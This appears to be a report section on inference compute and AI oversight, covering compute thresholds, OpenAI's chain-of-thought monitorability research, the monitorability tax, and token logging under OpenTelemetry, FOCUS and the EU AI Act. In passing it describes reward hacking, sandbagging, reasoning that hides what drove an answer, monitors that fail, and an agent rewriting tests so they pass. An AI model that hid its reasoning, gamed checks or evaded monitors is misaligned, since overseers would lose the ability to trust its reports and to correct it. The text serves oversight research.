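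Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, replies with data from published test scores. The scores rise with inference compute but level off in every period studied, and models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget. Of two related open models, the larger had nine times the training compute and gained about five times as much per extra token on difficult scientific programming. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute thresholds remain useful, but that regulators should allow for the jump in performance that inference compute can produce.

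Ruiloba Portilla estimates that using 10 times less training compute requires about 25 times more inference compute, although the token counts given for one test (1.6 million against 111,300) imply about 14 times. At those rates, using 1,000 times less training compute, as in Ord's example, would require roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times more inference compute, a range that includes Ord's figure of 10,000. The disagreement is over whether a smaller model keeps improving with that much more inference before its performance levels off.

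Ord concedes that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can overcome, but he expects companies to keep pushing it further out. AISI's results support that expectation for agents, since all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on its cyber tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so larger budgets widened the gap between them. If newer models generally also have more training compute, a training-compute threshold would still pick out the most dangerous models, but it would be a poor guide to whether the models below it are safe.

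Ord also describes how a company could get around the rules without involving a customer, by having a model reason at length, training the next model on the results and repeating the cycle. Under the EU Act, this compute counts towards the threshold, but the rules apply only once the company puts the model on the European market. Ruiloba Portilla finds this concern harder to dismiss because the cost of reaching a given score on a common index of AI ability has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Public data don't show whether any company runs such a cycle.

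Ord proposes, among other remedies, a second, lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference compute, which would complicate the rules. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Regulators could also base the threshold on tests of what models can do with a large token budget. According to Ord, the EU Act would allow this but California's law would not. Regulators would then have to set the token budget for the tests, and in AISI's example the model would score 5% or 30% depending on that budget.

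## OpenAI's study of reasoning length and oversight

A larger token budget makes an agent more capable and gives its overseers more to read. Developers often use a second model, called a monitor, to read what an agent does and writes and to flag cheating or other bad behaviour. Some of the evidence appears only in the agent's reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an agent had to fix a small code repository, and its reasoning revealed reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work. A model that reasons less leaves less of this evidence, so limiting reasoning to save money can also weaken a company's oversight.

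Researchers from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They also warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### How OpenAI tested monitors

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended. OpenAI uses a narrower, measurable definition, which is how well a monitor predicts a particular property of an agent's behaviour. The result depends on both the monitor and the agent, since the monitor may be too weak to understand the agent's reasoning, or the reasoning may leave out what matters.

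OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The company's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), lists 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which fall into three types:

- In intervention evaluations, the researchers change something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint that points to one answer. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
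- In process evaluations, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that lead to a result. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property evaluations, the researchers can reliably check a fact about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that fact from the reasoning or the actions.

The metric, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.76, while one that flags everything scores zero.

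Intervention evaluations have to estimate the share of answers the hint caused, because nobody can tell which individual answers it caused. Suppose a model chooses option B 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 choices of B, or 75%. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 60% of the B answers given with the hint, the researchers calculate its catch rate as 60/75, or 80%.

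OpenAI tested its own reasoning models, from o3-mini to GPT-5 Thinking, and compared them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Outsiders can read the full reasoning of all three comparison models.

### The effect of longer reasoning

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. Models were also generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Scores varied by type of behaviour and were very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An operator therefore can't assume that a given number of extra tokens will improve oversight by a fixed amount.

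OpenAI varied reasoning length by changing the effort level, so the study does not show how cutting reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens affects monitorability. Such a cut might remove the passage a monitor needs.

Limits during training may also affect oversight. OpenAI points out that limiting a model's time or tokens during reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to reason less. The JetBrains study of training caps found that a small model did reason less, but did not measure whether it became harder to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little.

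One evaluation, which tested sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), seemed to show a decline late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the decline to noise. They had sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every problem where the intervention seemed to have an effect. With so few samples, an intervention that does nothing will seem to have an effect about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that doesn't exist.

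The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. After this correction, the apparent decline disappeared, but too few sandbagging problems remained late in training for a reliable score. The December results used the older method, so their intervention scores are less certain than they looked.

### The monitorability tax

Raising a model's reasoning effort usually makes it both more capable and easier to monitor. To separate these effects, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and ran each at several effort levels. It then compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

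A small model at high effort could match a large model at low effort and be easier to monitor. This is probably because the small model has to write down more of its work, while the large model does more computation per token and so can do more of its thinking inside the network, where a monitor that reads text cannot see it.

OpenAI calls the downside of this choice the monitorability tax. The small model either needs more inference compute to match the large model's capability or, with the same compute, is slightly less capable than the large model even at a higher effort level.

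The evidence for the tax comes from one training run at each model size, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

### Adding oversight to a budget

The example below uses invented token counts and prices to show how an operator could budget for the tax. An agent makes 40 calls, as in the opening section, and the operator can choose between two models that do the job equally well. The large model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the smaller one costs half as much. All of the agent's input comes from the cache, at a tenth of the normal input price.

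The monitor is a cheaper model that costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. It checks every call, rereads the earlier text from its cache, and writes 1,000 tokens each time.

| | Large model, low effort | Smaller model, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per call | 500 | 4,000 |
| Input | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| Reasoning | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Visible output | $1.00 | $0.50 |
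| Cost of the run | $3.20 | $5.10 |
| Monitor | $0.43 | $0.84 |
| Total | $3.63 | $5.94 |

For 1,000 runs of the smaller model, the operator could enter $3,200 for the work itself and, for oversight, $1,900 for the monitorability tax and $840 for the monitor. The work and the tax together come to $5.10 per run. For that amount, the large model could use about 1,450 reasoning tokens per call, which would probably make it more capable than the smaller model but harder to monitor.

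The smaller model with its monitor costs $2,310 more per 1,000 runs than the large one with its monitor. The extra cost is worthwhile if the clearer reasoning lets the monitor stop one more incident in those runs that would have cost more than $2,310. An agent that can make payments might meet that condition, while one that summarises documents probably wouldn't. The smaller model also takes longer. If both models generate 80 tokens a second, its reasoning takes 33 minutes, compared with about 4 for the large model, although smaller models usually run faster. OpenAI did not include waiting time in its comparison.

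A single monitor check at the end of the run would cost about 22 cents, but it could only report harm after the fact. Checking every call without a cache would cost $4.72, almost as much as the run.

Reviewing false alarms may cost more than running the monitor. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 harmless runs and an engineer paid $165 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged run, the reviews cost $1,375.

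Spending more compute on the monitor can also improve oversight. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped a monitor more when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

A cheaper option is to question the agent afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This helped most at low reasoning effort. Showing the monitor only the model's reply helped less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The operator needs to pay for follow-ups only when a run looks suspicious. In the example, a follow-up would cost about 17 cents if the large model used 2,000 reasoning tokens to answer it.

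Most customers of closed models can't build such a monitor because the vendor hides the raw reasoning. They can check only actions and summaries. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning whenever the model uses tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes significant compute but gives no figure. A company that runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning but has to pay for its own monitor.

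Such a company can also test whether extra reasoning helps on its own tasks. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade whether a human could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. The leading models they tested scored well. The researchers recommend using the method to supplement tests in which a model deliberately tries to evade monitoring.

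### What longer reasoning can leave out

A long explanation can omit the reason for an answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions and found that, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Such omissions don't always prevent monitoring. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. A monitor can still follow the reasoning by filling in that step. Leaving out a hint is more serious because the monitor may have no other way to determine why the model chose its answer.

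Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that a model's reasoning can omit what influenced its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Some researchers had argued that omissions occur mainly on easy tasks, where the model already has its answer and writes a justification afterwards, and that a monitor should be able to rely on the reasoning on hard tasks. Bürger and colleagues gave open-weight models difficult medical diagnoses and counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

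One possible explanation is that a task needs written reasoning for only some steps. A model might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, for example, but take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step, which a larger budget would not make visible. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour of interest itself takes sustained reasoning, but they have not tested this. Their tasks were also harmless, and a patient's sex can be a legitimate clue to a diagnosis, so the results do not show how often monitors would miss deliberate misconduct.

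Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), an AISI study, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

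The same number of reasoning tokens can therefore provide less oversight on a newer model. GPT-6 Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Raising Astra's reasoning effort may not restore the monitorability lost in the change of model. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue, because models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning.

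A monitor can do worse when it reads the reasoning. In an AISI security simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The agent's reasoning may have made violations sound justified. The result conflicts with the 2025 study, but it comes from a single simulation with one pair of models.

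An operator could reduce this risk by running a second monitor that sees only the actions and investigating anything that either monitor flags. In the example above, the second monitor would add about 37 cents to each run, plus the cost of reviewing its false alarms.

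## Keeping records of compute use: OpenTelemetry and the EU AI Act

Customers who can't read an agent's reasoning can still record how much compute each run used, because vendors return token counts with every response. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has named the fields that a program should log as it runs. A billing standard called FOCUS names the fields for invoices. The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for some systems from December 2027, but its logging rules don't mention compute.

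### What a useful record contains

A useful record identifies the run, the agent and the user, so that an operator can trace a cost to its source. It includes the model and the effort level, because both affect how many tokens a task uses. It counts input, cached, reasoning and output tokens separately. It also includes the duration, the tool calls and the reason the run stopped, since a run that hit a cap can cost as much as one that finished.

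OpenTelemetry's basic unit is a span, which records one operation and its start and end times. An agent run can produce one span for the whole run, one for each model call and one for each tool call, and a shared identifier links them. The invented record below describes the 40-call run from the opening section.

```
trace_id                                  4f1c09d2
start_time                                2026-12-01 09:00:00
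end_time                                  2026-12-01 09:31:40
gen_ai.operation.name                     invoke_agent
gen_ai.agent.name                         test-repair
gen_ai.provider.name                      openai
gen_ai.request.model                      gpt-6-astra
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens                 1200000
gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens      1150500
gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens  49500
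gen_ai.usage.output_tokens                100000
gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens      80000
gen_ai.response.finish_reasons            ["stop"]
acme.user                                 user-117
acme.effort                               medium
acme.budget_usd                           15.00
acme.stop_reason                          finished
```

The field names that begin with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields for AI systems. The list has no field for the user, the effort level, the budget or the reason the whole run stopped, so the invented company, Acme, had to add the last four lines. The list also has no field for prices, and the only limit it includes is the maximum number of output tokens for a single call.

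If the records omit the budget, someone reading them later may not be able to tell whether a run finished or was cut off. A run that finished well within a $15 budget can have nearly the same token counts as one that software halted at a $7 budget. The finish reason doesn't always distinguish them. It is "length" when a call reaches its output limit, but if a system such as Microsoft's TokenOps refuses the next call, the last completed call looks normal.

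Some of the counts overlap, because reasoning tokens are part of the output count and cached tokens are part of the input count. Adding all five usage fields in the sample would give 2.58 million tokens, almost twice the true total of 1.3 million. Vendors also count differently. Anthropic reports cached and uncached input separately, so a program that follows OpenTelemetry has to add them before it fills in the input field.

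### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry's AI fields keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including new fields for cached tokens in 1.40 and one for reasoning tokens in 1.41. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the AI fields into a separate repository in June 2026. The fields still had "Development" status there, and the repository had no official release by 21 August.

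The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation and the provider in every agent record. Token counts are recommended but not required, so a program can follow the standard without recording any compute use.

Upgrades can also leave the same data recorded under two names. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, but OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep sending the old names until the developer opts in to the new ones. A company whose programs send a mix of old and new names will undercount its usage if its dashboard searches only for the new name.

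### FOCUS and the Tokenomics Foundation

An operator's own records show what its programs did, but the vendor decides what to charge. The technology news site The Next Web quotes a finance director at the travel company Priceline who already sees discrepancies between vendor-reported usage and Priceline's own data, though the article doesn't give their size or cause. Comparing the two is hard when each vendor labels its charges differently, a problem that SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) calls a "data normalization crisis".

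FOCUS, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, gives bills from different vendors the same columns. The FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage technology spending, supports it. According to the foundation, FOCUS records a charge for a million input tokens as a quantity in one column and a unit in another. Version 1.4, ratified in June 2026, helps finance teams match usage to invoices. *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) leaves token economics to version 1.5, which the foundation planned to ratify on 3 December.

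The FinOps Foundation's *What’s coming in FOCUS 1.5, and what is not* describes new labels for the model, its developer, input or output, and whether the tokens came from a cache. These labels are recommended but not required. Reasoning tokens that a vendor meters separately are labeled "Output", and there is no label for effort. A customer who wants to know whether longer reasoning or longer answers raised the bill will therefore usually need other records, such as OpenTelemetry's.

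FOCUS 1.5 also adds columns for the user or service account behind a charge and for the key that account used. The account's identifier stays the same when the company replaces a key, so the account column is useful for finding out who spent the money, and the key column for investigating a particular key. If many people share one gateway, the bill may show only the gateway.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Tokenomics Foundation on 4 August 2026 to standardise how companies measure the cost and value of AI. Estrada (2026) describes its aim as connecting token costs to business value. The Linux Foundation's (2026) roadmap includes definitions of input, output, reasoning and cached tokens, a standard way to calculate cost per call, and support for token data in FOCUS. The Tokenomics Foundation had 30 initial members, including IBM, Oracle and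 JPMorganChase. The published list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose meters supply much of the data.

One founding member, Laurent Gil, president of the software company Cast AI, questions the emphasis. He says the industry is "standardizing the meter in the middle and ignoring both ends", meaning that few companies know what a token costs to produce or what its use achieves.

### What an operator can calculate

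Much of the value of token records comes from three calculations. The average number of reasoning tokens per call shows whether a model has started to reason more or less. The cost per completed task is the cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks completed. The third compares each run's cost with the usual cost and triggers an alert when it is far higher.

The invented series below shows the first two for an agent that makes 100 runs a day. Its costs are based on GPT-6 Astra's prices and the growing history from the opening section.

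| Day | Reasoning tokens per call | Calls per run | Cost per run | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2,000 | 40 | $6.77 | 80 | $8.46 |
| Tuesday | 2,050 | 39 | $6.68 | 81 | $8.25 |
| Wednesday | 1,960 | 41 | $6.87 | 80 | $8.59 |
| Thursday | 900 | 52 | $6.22 | 62 | $10.03 |
| Friday | 920 | 51 | $6.13 | 63 | $9.73 |

The anomaly begins on Thursday, when reasoning per call falls by more than half. The agent makes more calls, perhaps because it has to correct its mistakes, and completes fewer tasks. Each run costs less than on Wednesday, but the cost per completed task rises by 17%. Cost per call, the measure on the Tokenomics Foundation's roadmap, falls from 16.8 to 12.0 cents, so an operator tracking only that measure would see an improvement.

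Ordinary variation could not plausibly explain the drop. Suppose average reasoning per call varies between runs with a standard deviation of 600 tokens. For the average of n independent runs, the standard deviation is:

600 / √n

With 100 runs a day, the standard deviation of the daily average is 60 tokens, so an alert set at three standard deviations would catch a drop of 180 tokens, or 9%. Thursday's drop was 1,060 tokens. With only 10 runs a day, a drop would have to reach about 570 tokens to trigger the alert.

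The operator would then look for the cause. A lower value in the effort field would point to a changed default. OpenTelemetry also has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, and a difference between them could reveal a substitution. If neither the effort value nor the model had changed, the vendor might have altered the amount of reasoning at a named level, as OpenAI did several times in ChatGPT.

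The share of calls with a reasoning count of zero is easy to calculate from the same records. It would reveal turns without reasoning, like those Cherny found in the Claude Code transcripts, more clearly than an average does.

Calculating the cost per completed task also requires a record of which tasks succeeded. OpenTelemetry has fields for the name of an evaluation and its result, such as "pass" or "fail", so a test suite's result can be recorded with the token counts. If the test is weak, it will count some failed tasks as completed, and the cost per completed task will look lower than it is.

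### An alert at the 99th percentile

To set the threshold, the operator sorts the agent's last 1,000 runs from cheapest to most expensive and uses the cost of the 990th. If that run cost $14 and the agent's work doesn't change, about one run in 100 will cost more than $14.

At 100 runs a day, this means about one false alarm a day. Checking it takes an engineer ten minutes, which costs $27.50 at $165 an hour. At 10,000 runs a day, the same rule would produce about 100 false alarms and almost 17 hours of checking a day, so a busy operator needs a higher threshold or an automatic first check.

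The rule works well against loops. If the example agent got stuck and kept calling the model, it would pass $14 on its 76th call, after about 40 minutes at the generation speed assumed earlier. By its 400th call, after about three and a half hours, it would have cost $139. Someone who responded promptly to the alert could prevent most of that cost.

This only works if the software keeps a running total of compute as calls finish. OpenTelemetry normally sends a span when the operation finishes, so the record for the whole run doesn't arrive until it ends.

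Operators need a separate threshold for each kind of work, because $14 may be normal for a large code migration and alarming for a support ticket. They also need enough history, because with only 100 past runs, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two most expensive. If those runs were stuck in loops, the threshold will be too high to catch the next loop. An upper limit would not have caught Thursday's change in the series above, because the runs became cheaper.

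### What the records catch and what they miss

A stolen key is harder to spot in an operator's own logs because the thief's calls don't pass through the operator's programs. The vendor still charges for those calls. Suppose the logs show 90 million output tokens for a key in one month and the vendor bills for 130 million. The other 40 million might come from a thief, an agent that nobody connected to the logging system, or calls that a program lost track of after a connection failed. The new FOCUS columns would at least show which key to investigate.

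| Problem | What changes in the records | Likely to be caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | More calls and a higher cost in one run | Yes, while it is running |
| Changed default | Reasoning per call shifts across many runs | Yes, after enough runs |
| Stolen key | The bill exceeds the company's own records | Yes, if someone compares them |
| Cheap harmful act | Often nothing | No |
| Wrong answer | Often nothing | Only if something checks the result |

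An agent might email a customer list to the wrong person using 300 output tokens, which cost 1.5 cents at GPT-6 Astra's prices. No cost threshold would detect that. The contents of the tool call would show the error, but OpenTelemetry warns that they may include sensitive information, and a company that logs only token counts won't have them.

Cheating can make the figures look better. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that it always passes may finish sooner than one that fixes the fault. The records would then show a completed task with fewer tokens, and the cost per completed task would fall.

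Costs are more useful for detecting attacks that inflate the bill, such as the malicious tools Zhang and colleagues studied. OpenAI's monitors checked an agent's actions and reasoning for cheating, not its token counts. Neither study shows that token counts alone reveal misbehaviour, so a compute alert is at best a reason to examine a run more closely.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or controlling borders. They also include AI in certain products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. An agent that writes ordinary business software normally falls outside both groups.

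Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and overseeing its operation. The text, published in the European Commission's *Article 12*, doesn't mention tokens, compute or cost.

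The article sets minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. The logs must record the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The times are the closest of these to a measure of compute, but they would be a poor measure of how much a model reasoned.

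Article 19 covers the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and also requires it to monitor how the system operates. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

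A company that builds a recruitment tool on another vendor's model can keep only the logs it controls, which usually means token counts and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply. That agreement could cover usage data.

The EU AI Act lets providers decide whether a change in compute use is an event worth recording. If a vendor's update halved the reasoning tokens a recruitment tool used per decision, the decisions might get worse, and a token log would help the provider find out when the change happened.

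The duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they were to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
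| Systems already in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendments also moved machinery to a group of products that Article 12 does not directly apply to. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

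The amended Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order an operator under its direct supervision to keep all data needed to check compliance, even beyond the required minimum. Such an order could cover token records if the operator had created them.

California's law on advanced AI, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It does not require them to report how much inference compute their agents consume.

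### Reporting the compute used inside AI companies

Developers could report the inference compute they give the agents they run internally. A regulator could use these reports to see when a company was expanding the cycle that Ord describes, in which one model's long reasoning trains the next. The regulator could also see whether internal runs had far larger token budgets than the developer's safety tests. If they did, AISI's results suggest that the tests would understate what those agents can do.

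The simplest disclosure would be a quarterly total, perhaps divided into customer use, software development and AI research. Reporting the size of the largest runs would add information that a total doesn't show. Ten thousand runs of 100,000 tokens and ten runs of 100 million both use a billion tokens, but only the second group would go beyond what most safety tests cover.

Companies can reasonably object to disclosing their compute use, because competitors could infer from a sudden rise in compute for one kind of research that the company thinks it is promising. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce this risk, but would also prevent outside researchers from checking the figures. The amended AI Act offers a partial model for confidentiality, because companies under investigation by the AI Office can see its case file only on terms that protect other parties' business secrets.

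How much these records affect privacy depends on their level of detail. The new FOCUS columns can include an employee's email address beside each charge, which would let a manager closely track one person's work. Amazon's experience with leaderboards suggests that employees change their behaviour when they know someone is counting their tokens. A company could disclose its totals without naming anyone, and OpenTelemetry can record token counts without storing the text of conversations.

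The burden is harder to judge. Cloud and AI vendors already meter customers' tokens for billing, but they don't need to invoice themselves, so their records of internal use may be less complete. Regulators have reason to be careful about adding duties, since the EU postponed its own logging rules after finding compliance harder than expected.

Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing companies. A large model performs more computation per token than a small one, so a developer could double its computation while reporting the same number of tokens. Chip hours or floating-point operations would measure computation better but would not show how long any single agent had worked. A regulator interested in both would need the total computation and the token counts of the longest runs.
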